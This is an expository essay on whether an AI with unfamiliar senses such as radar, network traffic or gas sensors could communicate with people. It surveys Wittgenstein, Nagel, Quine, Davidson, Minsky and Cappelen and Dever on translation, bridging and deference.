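# Could a general AI with non-biological perception communicate meaningfully with humans?

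## What it would mean to communicate with a non-biological mind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. People learn about the world through a handful of senses, and much of human language developed to describe what they perceive, such as colours, smells, and whether things are near, heavy or loud. An AGI need not share any of these senses. Its builders could connect it to radar, gas sensors or the traffic on a computer network, or give it only text. Long before anyone could build such a system, philosophers of language discussed whether it and people could understand each other.

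In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls AI "grown more than designed" and warns of "an alien intellect exceeding our own". In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish four meanings of "alien": unusual abilities (where they place Pachocki's remark), unusual goals, ideas that people would probably never have thought of but can follow once they hear them, and concepts that nobody can translate into human ones.

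The topic contains two questions that are easily confused. Does the way a mind perceives determine which concepts it can have? If two minds have different concepts, does that prevent them from communicating? Someone could answer yes to the first and no to the second, holding that a mind that perceives by radar would form its own categories but that people could still learn its vocabulary. It is also coherent to answer no to the first and yes to the second. Two minds with identical eyes and ears might have different concepts because of their training, their goals or the size of their memories, and fail to understand each other for that reason.

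### Concepts, ontologies and what goes on inside a network

A *concept* here is a distinction that a mind uses to sort things, predict and act, whether or not it has a word for it. A cook who can smell that butter is about to burn has a concept of that smell even if she has never named it. An agent's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses "ontology" for the model with which an artificial agent predicts the results of its actions, and points out that the agent's goal may be stated in terms of that model.

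Asking whether a machine has concepts requires a rough picture of a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes one using SmartCredit, a fictional program that scores loan applicants. Its "neurons" are small mathematical functions arranged in layers. Each takes in a list of numbers, does some arithmetic and passes the result to the next layer. Every connection has a weight that determines how much it counts. Training sets these weights automatically, using a database of millions of old cases. The program repeatedly scores a past customer, compares its score with a human assessor's, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

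An *activation* is the list of numbers that such a network computes at one point while processing an input. In the SmartCredit story, Lucie, an applicant the bank has rejected, points at one of these numbers (13,483, somewhere in the middle layers) and asks what it shows about her. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself.

If a neural network has concepts at all, its *representations* are the place to look for them. A representation is a pattern in the activations that tracks some feature of the input and affects what the network does. The second condition is needed because, as Pierucci and colleagues observe, anyone can draw an arbitrary boundary through the space of possible activations and so define a "property" of the network, but most of these properties play no part in its workings. If some pattern in SmartCredit grew stronger whenever an applicant had missed payments,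 and suppressing the pattern raised the score, that would be good evidence that the pattern represents missed payments.

*Translation* means matching an expression of one mind with an expression of another that has the same content. This definition follows Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. It is strict because no translator can succeed if the listener has no expression with the same content.

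### Fewer senses, different senses, more data

"Not constrained by biological perception" covers at least three situations, and they put different kinds of pressure on the idea that perception fixes concepts.

A mind might have fewer senses than people do, and in the extreme case it would know the world only through text. Many critics of language models hold that words without sensory contact mean nothing to the system that produces them. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues against the broader claim behind this view, that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. He imagines a "pure thinker" with no senses or mental imagery that starts with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and going on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. None of this seems to require senses. He then adds concepts of self,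 logic, cause, law and truth, none of which has an obvious sensory ingredient. But he thinks the pure thinker could have only an incomplete grasp of concepts like red, painful and loud.

A pure thinker that could also read and write could refer to many more things. It would pick up "Obama" or "water" from other people's sentences, much as newspaper readers pick up the names of people they have never met, because the words trace back to the man and the substance. It would also learn to use "red" competently, though still at second hand.

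The argument rests on such a thinker being conceivable, and on there being no good reason to rule it out. The most direct reason would be what Chalmers calls strong concept empiricism, the thesis that sensory experience or sensory representation goes into the making of every concept, "two" included. He reads the psychological evidence as supporting only the weaker thesis that it goes into some of them. Some psychologists and philosophers do defend the strong version for humans, so the matter isn't closed, but Chalmers notes that even Lawrence Barsalou, one of its leading defenders, allows that an AI might have concepts with no sensory basis. Chalmers himself describes his case as a brisk overview, and he does not claim that existing language models think. If he is right, perception fixes some concepts and leaves a large stock of abstract ones open to any mind whatever. (Whether text input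 is itself a sense depends on the definition. It is one if a sense is any channel from outside, and arguably not if a sense requires rich experience.)

A mind might instead have different senses, such as radar. Researchers have already trained networks on nearly raw radar signals. Mueller, Zanca and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Raw-IQ Radar Encoder for Cross-Sensor Human Sensing*, used recordings of moving people from four types of radar. Each frame is a grid of just over a million numbers (128 × 4 × 4 × 256 × 2), some of which are padding. The network learned to compress each frame into 256 numbers and reconstruct from them a set of two-dimensional maps of the echo, such as distance against speed. This training used no labels to indicate that people were present or what they were doing. The researchers then froze the network and trained a small second program to identify human categories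 from the 256 numbers: everyday activities, gestures, American Sign Language signs and ways of walking. On people not included in the training data, the system identified activities with 93% accuracy and hand gestures with 82.5%.

So a sense that no person has can yield distinctions from which human ones can be recovered. This is weak evidence against the idea that a foreign sense must bring a wholly foreign ontology, because the recordings showed people doing things that people have names for, and a classifier that detects only named gestures cannot reveal what else the 256 numbers encode.

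Other sensors are further from human life. In *Talk Like a Packet*, Mayhoub, Foh and colleagues (2026) train the type of network that underlies language models to classify, predict and generate internet traffic. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) describes the inputs to several such systems. netFound receives the headers and contents of data packets and the gaps between their arrivals, while ET-BERT receives only the contents, possibly encrypted, of the first five packets in a flow. Electronic noses are arrays of gas sensors that respond together to whatever is in the air. *SCENT* (2026), which trains a model to predict smells from chemical measurements, describes their signals as non-specific and hard to interpret chemically. Pierucci and colleagues point out that an instrument like this divides up the physical world differently from a human nose, so a network that learns from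 it may come to rely on stable, useful distinctions for which people have no category and no short description. This is only a possibility, because unfamiliar input does not show that a network has formed unfamiliar concepts.

Finally, a mind might take in far more data at once. Cappelen and Dever describe an imaginary community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining system goes through medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media and GPS traces, and picks out a single factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor could be a disease that doctors haven't named yet. It could also be what they call alien content, something that cuts across "disease", "violence" and every other category people would think to check. A person could read any one of those records, but the unfamiliar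 concept comes from reading them all together. This suggests that exotic senses are only one route to exotic concepts.

### Why language models are an imperfect stand-in

Most of what researchers know about machine concepts comes from language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in a large body of human writing. Developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap with human concepts for this reason. Success in communicating with a language model is therefore weak evidence that humans could communicate with a mind that formed without human text. Failure would be stronger evidence that they couldn't, because the conditions were favourable, unless it came from some quirk of present-day models. An exotic sensor doesn't show that a mind formed without human text. *Foundation Models for Wireless Communications*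 (2026), a survey, distinguishes systems that start out as language or image models and later learn about radio signals from "wireless-native" systems that learn from radio signals from the start. Only the wireless-native systems come close to a mind formed without human text.

### What counts as communicating

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) are fairly hopeful that humans and machines can communicate despite having different concepts. They assume that the concepts differ even where the same word seems to fit both, as with the "sentiment" of a piece of writing. They don't expect larger models to close the gap, and think that superhuman ones will probably widen it. They propose introducing new words. They grant that a long enough description in existing words might do the same job, but reply that a conversation soon stalls if the speakers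 have to describe a house every time they want to mention one. They also concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, so a new word helps only if the learner is able to grasp the concept. Cappelen and Dever reach a compatible conclusion. They think that where strict translation fails, people might still find a content of their own that does a similar job, or use the machine's terms as it does until they acquire its concept.

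Part of the disagreement is about what "communicate" means. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, distinguishes a broad sense, common in biology, from a narrower one that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. In the broad sense, communication is any exchange of information in which sending and receiving are both designed for that purpose, and a chatbot that answers a question correctly qualifies. The narrower sense requires that the speaker openly intend to get something across and that the listener recognise the intention. In an example Bonard adapts from Grice, Ludo secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect her. This plants a belief but does not count as communication in the narrower sense. It would count if Ludo looked the detective in the eye and threw the handkerchief down in front of him, because he would then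 be openly telling the detective that Merel did it.

Whether a machine can have intentions of that kind is a hard question, but we can make a lot of progress without answering it by asking how much of a message the recipient understands. A message may convey what to do, a fact, a reason, a goal, or what an experience is like. These five levels of communication have very different requirements.

A hypothetical power station has a monitoring AI that picks up vibrations no person can hear or feel. It sorts them by a property that has no human word, which the engineers have agreed to call G. The AI sends a message: "Shut down turbine 3. Its G is rising."

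The operators need only "shut down" and "turbine 3" to know *what to do*. They could obey correctly for years while treating the rest as noise.

The operators can grasp the fact that rising G predicts failure without knowing what G is, as long as they treat "G" as the name of something. They could compare the AI's readings with repair records and find, for example, that most turbines with rising G broke down within a week. The readings would then give them a reliable warning of failure, but they would depend entirely on the AI for their use of "G".

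The *reason* is why G predicts failure, and whether engineers can understand it depends on what G is. G might rise when a hairline crack lets two parts of the shaft slip out of step. An engineer can follow that, and G would then be a new word for something physics could already describe. But G may instead be a weighted pattern across ten thousand frequencies that no shorter formula captures. The AI could print out the whole pattern, but the engineers, like Lucie, would have every number and still not know why those numbers come before a breakdown.

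The *goal* is what the AI is trying to achieve by sending the message. It might be trying to prevent accidents, get as much electricity as possible out of the station over the year, or keep G low. All three goals would produce the same message that evening, but they would conflict if the easiest way to lower G were to run the turbine at a speed that wrecks its bearings. Keeping G low is also the hardest of the three goals to put into words, because it is stated in the AI's ontology. Operators who know G only as a reading on a screen can point to the goal but can't explain what it means.

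Whether the AI experiences anything is an open question, so it may have no experience of sensing G to convey. If it does, the engineers probably can't learn what that experience is like. Chalmers compares his pure thinker to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who has spent her life in a black and white room and understands "red" only through other people's words and through its mathematical structure. The comparison applies equally well to the engineers, who would understand G only through the AI's words and through G's mathematical structure.

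Communication can succeed at one level without succeeding at the level below. An operator may be quite sure that the AI is trying to protect the machinery without knowing why. Messages also have to go from the operators to the AI. Suppose the operators answer, "Not tonight, the hospital is on that line." An AI that has only ever received vibrations and short commands could take this as an instruction to wait. It might even learn to predict on which nights the operators will refuse. But their reason for refusing concerns sick people, and the turbine's vibrations contain no information about them.

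## Philosophical arguments about whether unlike minds can be understood

The monitoring AI in the power station has never been ill or visited anyone in hospital, and it cannot learn what a hospital is for from the vibrations it senses. Some philosophers hold that such a gap in experience firmly limits what one mind can understand of another. Others think it limits understanding less than it seems to, and Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a language nobody could translate makes no sense. Most of these arguments are older than modern AI, and they apply to different levels of communication.

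### Wittgenstein's lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, which appeared in 1953, two years after his death, contains the remark "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Many readers take it as the conclusion of an argument about language:

1. Words have meaning only as part of the activities in which speakers use them. Wittgenstein calls a pattern of such activities a "form of life".
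2. Humans and lions do not share a form of life.
3. So humans could not understand a lion's words, however clearly it spoke.

The argument extends easily to machines. *Artificial Forms of Life* (Sunday Grève, 2023) quotes the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who holds that understanding requires a common form of life and that artificial systems can never share ours.

Wittgenstein's examples make the premise about words and activities plausible. Someone pointing at a blue vase may be pointing at its shape or its colour, and the hand moves the same way in both cases. Wittgenstein says the difference depends on what happened before and after, not on a special inner act. He also notes that we say a dog is afraid its master will beat it, but not that it is afraid its master will beat it tomorrow. A trainer could teach the dog to howl on cue as if in pain, but the dog wouldn't be pretending, because its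 life lacks everything else that goes with pretence. By the same reasoning, an AI could use the word "hope" in all the right places without hoping for anything.

Scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein meant the lion to illustrate this. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, describes the remark's "incredibly muddled reception", and Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, reviews several of the readings. Some zoologists treat the remark as a factual claim about lions and reply that lions are fairly easy to understand. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker think the point is that a lion's natural behaviour is too different from ours for any noise it made to count as speech. Hanjo Glock thinks the point is that lions might have a language of growls and roars that we could never learn. Schroeder objects that the German sentence is about understanding *him*, the lion,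 and doesn't mention his language. Wittgenstein also held that we could not call noises a language if we could not learn to understand them, so he can hardly have had an unlearnable language in mind.

Schroeder bases his own reading on the manuscripts. In an early draft, Wittgenstein adds that the lion's behaviour makes him an enigma to us. In a later one, he says we might fail to understand a person who expressed everything "within him", for instance because he gets angry when we see no reason for it. Schroeder concludes that Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that understanding others means seeing what goes on inside their minds. A male lion that takes over a pride may kill his predecessor's male cubs. If he plainly told us beforehand, we would understand every word and find him just as strange. Sandis (2015), in *'If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats'*, likewise reads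 Wittgenstein as distinguishing between understanding a person and understanding the meaning of their words. Wittgenstein himself compares the situation to that of a traveller who has mastered a strange country's language but still can't understand its people.

If Schroeder is right, the remark concerns reasons, and perhaps goals, far more than instructions or facts. The lion announces exactly what he will do but gives no reason that we can make sense of. Researchers might one day translate an AI's internal states into perfect English and still be unable to make sense of its reasons. But Schroeder's lion speaks only one sentence. He might seem less strange after answering many questions, and nothing in the remark shows otherwise.

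When a male lion kills cubs, their mothers become fertile again sooner. This explains why natural selection favours the behaviour, but the lion could not offer it as his reason. Schroeder explains that Wittgenstein sharply distinguishes causes from reasons. A cause is an occurrence that produces the behaviour, while a reason is what the agent can honestly present to explain and justify it. By this distinction, an engineer who traces the activations that led to an AI's output has found a cause, but has not settled whether the AI had a reason.

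The argument about forms of life deserves an answer even if Wittgenstein never intended it. Sunday Grève accepts that having a human kind of mind depends on sharing the human form of life, but he denies that a machine would have to be alive to share it. He reads Wittgenstein's "form of life" as a pattern of activity. He then imagines a history in which humanoid robots have always lived among people in roughly equal numbers. They digest, sleep and grow up, and for thousands of years nobody notices that their heads contain something other than a human brain. Words like "intelligent" and "conscious" would have developed in that society to describe both groups, so discovering the difference would give neither group good grounds to decide that the other had never had a mind. Our own words for mental states also developed when people knew next to nothing about brains, and Sunday Grève concludes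 that these words would apply to such robots in their ordinary sense.

The philosopher John Searle held that anyone who opened a robot's head and found no brain should conclude that the robot was "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Sunday Grève attributes this conclusion to bias in favour of our own kind. He asks what you would think if your best friend's head popped open at dinner to reveal wires, and your friend calmly began to explain. His reply depends partly on readers reacting to this case as he does.

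Even if he is right, his result barely applies to a mind with unfamiliar senses. His robot has to match people in nearly every respect, including their limits of memory and speed, and he grants that a superhuman robot would seem not to meet this requirement. He also thinks no known animal shares any part of the human form of life. Yet he accepts that people describe dogs as afraid with some success, because a dog's fear resembles human fear, though the two are not the same state. So he should accept that we can say true and useful things about a creature whose form of life we don't share.

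Other philosophers treat sharing concepts as a matter of degree. Sandis, in *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals*, thinks that to share a concept is to share a form of life and its everyday practices, but he also credits dogs with some grasp of words like "wait" and "ball". Williams points out in *The Human Form of Life* that scholars disagree about whether a form of life is natural or cultural, and whether there is one or many. Cappelen and Dever are "reasonably optimistic" about understanding a talking lion, which resembles people in many relevant ways, and much less so about the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. In their view, AI systems are less like us than a lion is in some respects, since they plausibly have no appetites or fears, but more like us than our pets are in others, because people build them to sort things that people care about, such as tumours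 and stop signs.

A strict version of the argument is too strong, because it would also rule out what people already know about their dogs. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that people understand another mind less when they share fewer activities with it. This claim implies that people would have trouble understanding an AI's reasons and goals well before they had trouble understanding its instructions.

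### Nagel's bat

Many bats find their way and catch insects by listening to the echoes of their own cries. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel used them to argue that some facts about other minds lie beyond our reach:

1. There is something that it is like to be a bat.
2. We can grasp what an experience is like only if our own experience is similar enough to let us imagine it.
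3. Bat sonar is unlike any sense we have.
4. So we cannot know what it is like to be a bat, however much we learn about its brain and behaviour.

Nagel argues that a person who pictures hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in his mouth at night is imagining what it would be like for *him* to live as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

Daniel Dennett challenged the premise about imagination in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), arguing that careful research into what bats can and cannot detect would tell us a good deal about what their experience is like. Nagel himself thought people might develop a vocabulary for the structure of an experience that would mean something to people who could never have that experience.

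Nagel's argument casts doubt only on communication about what an experience is like. If a machine with sonar reports a wall four metres ahead, a person can understand the report completely and walk round the wall. Nagel similarly argues that a Martian scientist without vision could understand a rainbow or lightning as a physical event, though he would never acquire the human concept of a rainbow.

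The gap can still affect conversation in the other direction, because people often give experiences as their reasons. An AI that had never felt pain could learn what injures people and how hard they try to avoid it, which would be enough for many purposes but might not be enough for someone in mourning. Bonard describes a person who tells a friend about their grief and wants the friend to understand how it feels, beyond knowing that they are grieving and why. According to a view he calls radical affectivism, this sort of communication succeeds fully only if the listener can have such feelings. Even if that is true, it applies to only one type of conversation.

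### Quine's rabbit and Davidson's untranslatable language

W. V. Quine's argument, unlike Nagel's, applies even to reports about walls and rainbows. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", later tries the word out, and finds that people agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree when there is none. But "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" would fit their answers equally well, because a rabbit's parts and stages are present whenever the rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it. The linguist might ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first he has to translate the local word for "same". A rival translator who favours rabbit parts can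 translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as", and his translation will still fit all the answers.

Quine argues that observable behaviour is the only evidence for a translation, and that several incompatible translations would fit all possible behaviour. He concludes that none of them is uniquely correct. Critics have mostly attacked this inference. Noam Chomsky objected that theories in physics also go beyond the evidence, and that nobody infers that physics has no facts to find.

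Quine's indeterminacy of translation, if it exists, also holds between two neighbours who both speak English, so it is no special obstacle to talking with machines. In his gavagai example, the linguist writes down "rabbit" because he expects other people to pick out whole animals, as he does. A system that tracks radar echoes might instead pick out short-lived patches of reflecting surface, and an engineer who assumed otherwise could mistranslate it for a long time without noticing. Engineers can look inside a network to help rule out some hypotheses that behaviour leaves open, but Quine thought that even the complete physical truth about a speaker wouldn't single out one translation. In practice, ordinary ignorance is the more pressing problem, because two guesses about what an AI's word stands for may agree in every case so far and differ in the next one.

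Davidson adapted Quine's imaginary fieldwork and drew a more hopeful conclusion. He used the term *radical interpretation* for working out a speaker's meanings and beliefs from behaviour and circumstances alone, with no dictionary. This is difficult because the interpreter knows neither at the start. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted boats, with the rear mast in different places.) He may have misjudged the position of the rear mast, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can decide only by assuming that he is right about most other things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity.

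In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson turned to the claim that there could be a set of concepts wholly different from ours. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A wholly different set of concepts would belong to a language whose sentences were mostly true but which we could not translate at all.
2. We have no grasp of what it is for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translation. (To say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true just in case snow is white, one must already have translated the German.)
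3. So we can make no sense of a language that is mostly true and wholly untranslatable, and we could never recognise one.

Davidson also considered whether translation might fail across a chain of languages. English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians to translate Plutonian, while English speakers still couldn't translate Plutonian. He asked how we would know that what the Saturnian was doing counted as translating Plutonian. People who relied on a familiar AI to interpret an unfamiliar one would face the same difficulty, since they would have no independent sign that the familiar AI was interpreting the other.

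Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's argument concerns what *we* could recognise, and that the world may contain things we can't. He imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand general relativity. If nobody else existed, a philosopher among them could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that there was nothing there to understand, and he would be wrong. We might be just as unable to understand some other mind.

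Cappelen and Dever make two further replies, which stay closer to Davidson's own method. The first is that an interpreter may proceed properly and still find no match. We might recognise that an alien acts intelligently, guided by beliefs and desires, and that it sorts objects into groups, but find that none of our categories groups them in the same way. Davidson could answer that such an interpreter already understands a good deal, including which objects the alien is sorting and perhaps what it wants. He would be right, but he would also be conceding the point that matters for AI, which is that a mind can be mostly intelligible and still have some concepts that nobody can translate.

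Their other reply is that interpretation may not work on a machine at all, because an interpreter looks for beliefs, desires and rational action, and a machine may have no desires and only a rough analogue of belief. A follower of Davidson could respond by denying that such a machine has a language. But Cappelen and Dever also suggest that, because people create these systems to serve human desires, an interpreter might make sense of a system through its relations to its makers and users. The example they discuss most is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that did little except continue a text. An interpreter has much more evidence to work with when a system plans, acts and corrects itself, whatever its senses are like.

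### Minsky's case for convergence

Davidson's argument, if it works, shows that we would recognise some overlap with any mind that we could recognise as having a language. It doesn't explain why there should be any such overlap to find. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, tried to explain it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was writing about beings from other planets, and he expected people to be able to converse with them as long as they were willing to cooperate. He admitted that his arguments were "very weak". They come to this:

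1. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials.
2. Minds that develop under these limits tend to try simple ideas before complicated ones.
3. Simple ideas are sparse. Anything that closely resembles one of them turns out to be either the same idea or something vastly more complicated.
4. So minds with separate origins will arrive at some of the same ideas.

Minsky's evidence for sparseness came from an experiment with Turing machines, minimal computers that each consist of a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. He and his student Daniel Bobrow began listing every possible set of rules and looking at what each one did. Among the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one longer, repeatedly, which is a fragment of counting.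 Minsky inferred that a machine that counted differently would have to be so much more complicated that any search would find many ordinary counters first.

Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. Minsky considers leaving out the number 4. Two plus two must then equal something else, say 5, so 5 becomes even, and 7 and 9 must become even too. After these changes, the numbers have new names but their old properties. Treating 139 and 145 as the same number instead makes 6 equal 0 and 4 plus 5 equal 3, so the system is useless for keeping track of real things. Minsky's explanation is that a short list of rules can have a vast number of consequences, but there are very few short lists, so a slightly different short list that produces slightly different consequences hardly ever exists.

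He used the same idea to dismiss an old worry, that what you and I both call green might "really" be blue to one of us. If nobody could tell two meanings apart from outside, one is probably far more complicated, and both of us will have built the simpler one. Quine could reply that this predicts what speakers will do but doesn't make one translation correct. The idea is also harder to apply to minds with unlike senses, because what is simple for a mind depends on what it starts from. "Whole rabbit" may be the simplest idea for a creature with eyes but a complicated one for a system that receives echoes.

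Minsky thought his argument applied to more than numbers. He argued that any intelligence would need symbols for objects, causes and goals because it has to manage scarce resources. He also considered the suggestion that aliens might perceive whole scenes at once without dividing them into things. He answered that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a mind that didn't group them would never see the same thing twice and could learn nothing from experience. This is a good argument that a radar-based mind would break its input into parts, but it doesn't show that those parts would match the objects humans perceive.

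Beyond the simplest ideas, Minsky expected agreement on usefulness, simple programs and approximation by straight lines, which would let us discuss trade and basic facts of biology. We might also agree on principles of mental life, though he warned that we may meet all sorts of obstacles first. Sparseness has to fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. Minsky also allowed that beings far more advanced than we are might have concerns we couldn't follow, and that perhaps we would share only their ways of accounting for space and time.

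Arithmetic and simple physical facts are therefore a promising place to start a conversation with almost any mind. But humans could share the concept of a goal with an AI without knowing which goal it has. The experiment also covered only the smallest machines, whereas a large neural network can represent far more complicated distinctions and may not need to use the simplest ones. Researchers have since used the mathematics of natural latents to look for exact conditions under which two agents' concepts must match. Natural latents are hidden variables that account for what two parts of the data have in common and can be inferred from either part alone.

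### Contents that people do not have

Sparseness is least informative about complicated concepts, which is where Cappelen and Dever expect alien content. In their data-mining story, people lack a concept for the factor the system has found, but they know that its output sorts cases into those that have the factor and those that don't, as the word "infected" does. Given enough examples, people might learn to apply a new word for the factor themselves. Or they might have only a long list of things that have it, with no idea what those things have in common. They could then still look for a human concept that covers nearly the same cases.

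Cappelen and Dever imagine a map-making system whose designers let it revise its own methods in search of better ways to represent whatever is worth representing. It adopts projections that no cartographer would find natural, a non-Euclidean geometry, and symbols whose meanings depend on one another. It also merges spatial, temporal and political relations. A human reader would no longer know which marks stood for places and which described them, or whether that distinction still applied. Eventually, Cappelen and Dever suggest, it would not be surprising if nobody could recognise the result as a map. The thought experiment shows only that such an outcome is conceivable. It also gives the system unusual freedom, whereas a system that had to satisfy human customers would be under pressure to keep its maps readable.

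We also cannot assume that a machine's output has its usual meaning just because it is in English. Cappelen and Dever point out that GPT-3 might produce the words "Lucie is high risk" and mean something else by them, or nothing. To decide what the words mean, if anything, we need to know what gives words their meaning.

Cappelen and Dever favour *externalism*, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker, such as the surrounding world and the history of a word. In Saul Kripke's account, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of past uses leads back to him, even if the speaker's beliefs about him are mostly wrong. Cappelen and Dever apply this approach to SmartCredit, the fictional loan-scoring program. The bank tells Lucie that the same starting program, given different training data, could have ended up predicting people's political affiliation or favourite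 films. If the program's history helps to make its output a credit score, Lucie won't discover what the output means by studying the program's numbers alone.

On an externalist view, meaning depends less on how a speaker perceives things. A radar system and a sailor may detect a ship in entirely different ways, yet both can refer to it because both have been tracking it. But an unusual history could also give familiar words unfamiliar meanings. GPT-3 learned largely from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and Cappelen and Dever raise the possibility that what it means by "snow is white" depends in some obscure way on how the archive extracts and stores text. They also stress that names work as Kripke describes partly because people care about the person at the start of the chain and accept correction from experts, whereas an AI need not do either.

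This flexibility might let someone claim that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, and that rocks get their meanings from the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever answer that we have to ask what meanings are for. Human meanings help us explain what people do and judge whether their thinking is rational. Assigning meanings to a rock's quartz crystals does nothing like this. By contrast, if an AI guided the world economy by playing simulated games against itself and other systems, one might interpret its outputs as probability distributions over strategies for those games. Nobody talks in such terms, but the interpretation could be justified if it made the best sense of how well the AI guides the economy and adjusts itself to do so. This standard is useful, but the further an AI's activities are from ours, the harder it is to say what would count as making sense of them.

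Cappelen and Dever agree that strict translation is impossible if an AI has contents that people lack, but they offer two ways to proceed.

*Bridging* means finding a content of our own that corresponds to the alien one. Sometimes a similar or overlapping content is enough, as when a verbal description captures part of what a painting shows. In other cases, the two contents are linked by the role they play. "Ouch" expresses pain without reporting anything, while "I am in pain" is a report that can be true or false. On some philosophical theories the two have different contents, but a listener who treats every "ouch" as a report of pain can still communicate well enough.

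Cappelen and Dever apply this to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. An AI without the concept of injury cannot receive that instruction as it stands. Its designers could look for a concept the AI has that depends on facts about human flourishing and plays a similar part in its activities. Bridging seems good enough for many facts and requests, but it is riskier for a goal like this one, because two concepts can agree in all familiar cases and differ in a new one, where a mistake could injure somebody.

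*Integration* means acquiring the alien content and using it as the AI does. The quickest method is deference, which means letting the AI determine what a new word stands for. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways to do this. People could define "gloobish" as "having the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy but achieves little, since the word only abbreviates a description of the AI. Or they could use the AI to fix what "gloobish" stands for, without making the AI part of the word's meaning. If the AI is picking out some property P, then "gloobish" means P, and the content has entered our language.

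The difference shows when engineers retrain the AI and its light begins to track another feature. If "gloobish" is defined by the description, it now applies to different things. If the word had come to stand for P, it still stands for P, and someone can truly say that the AI's light no longer indicates what is gloobish.

Cappelen and Dever are not sure that this more useful kind of deference is possible with a machine. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them as a person who knows more, and an AI may not know anything in the required sense. Perhaps people cannot acquire the meanings of an alien language by deference at all. If those meanings come from causal interactions between speakers, people could join in by interacting with the AI for a while, but a machine may be unable to take part if they come from conventions of trust and truthfulness.

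Even if deference works, it would give limited help to a user who cannot apply the word unaided. People often rely on words they cannot apply themselves. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still ask whether the tree in his garden was an elm and understand that elms were dying of a disease. Someone who defers about "gloobish" can likewise ask questions and pass on warnings. But like the operators who knew G only as a reading on a screen, they could not tell when the AI had made a mistake.

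Putnam was in a better position than this user because he could have learned to recognise elms, and botanists check each other's work. If one AI is the only expert on what is gloobish, nobody else can correct it. A second system with the same sensors would help, as would any physical test that agreed with the AI often enough for disagreements to reveal the AI's errors.

### Whether a machine's outputs are communication at all

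All this assumes that the machine means something and is openly trying to get it across, as Grice's narrower sense of communication requires. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, failed that standard. It played a psychiatrist using about 200 lines of code. When a user mentioned her mother, it might reply, "Tell me more about your family." Many users felt that it understood them, but its code showed that it was matching keywords.

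Reading a modern neural network's code can't settle whether it has a goal of conveying information. Some philosophers have argued from the training objective, for instance that a system built only to complete text has no such goal. Bonard replies that a network might develop further goals during training, since working out what writers intend could be an efficient way to predict what they will write. He claims only that the objective alone can't rule this out, not that it happens.

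He therefore proposes a test that does not require analyzing the code. Researchers would first take the best theory of human communication and list the mental abilities it requires. They would then find or design experiments that detect those abilities and adapt them for an AI. If the AI did as well as people, that would be evidence that it can genuinely communicate with humans.

One ability on the list is keeping track of what other people believe. In a standard experiment, Sally puts her candy in a box and leaves, and someone moves it to a basket. To pass, the subject has to say that Sally will look in the box, where she wrongly thinks the candy still is. Another ability is understanding more than a sentence literally says. Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party, and Pauline answers, "He forgot his wallet." A competent listener concludes that Joe brought no beer. Bonard reports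 mixed results from 2023, when most researchers denied that language models had a human-like grasp of other people's beliefs and a few thought that GPT-4 came close. Those results are not reliable evidence about later models, and the design of the test is of more lasting interest.

An AI can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. An image classifier that seems to recognise cows may fail when the cow isn't standing on grass. BERT, an early language model, matched people on a test of language understanding but did badly when researchers changed the wording slightly. Bonard also adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a robot talks perfectly without understanding anything, because it answers every sentence by looking up what a certain person would have said. Bonard concludes that the tests must be fine-grained enough to reveal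 the process behind an answer, and he would include comparisons between activity in brains and in networks. The method also assumes that a mental state is a belief or an intention because of the role it plays in the mind. If communication required felt experience, an AI might pass every test and still not be communicating. Bonard replies that most theories of communication do not require felt experience.

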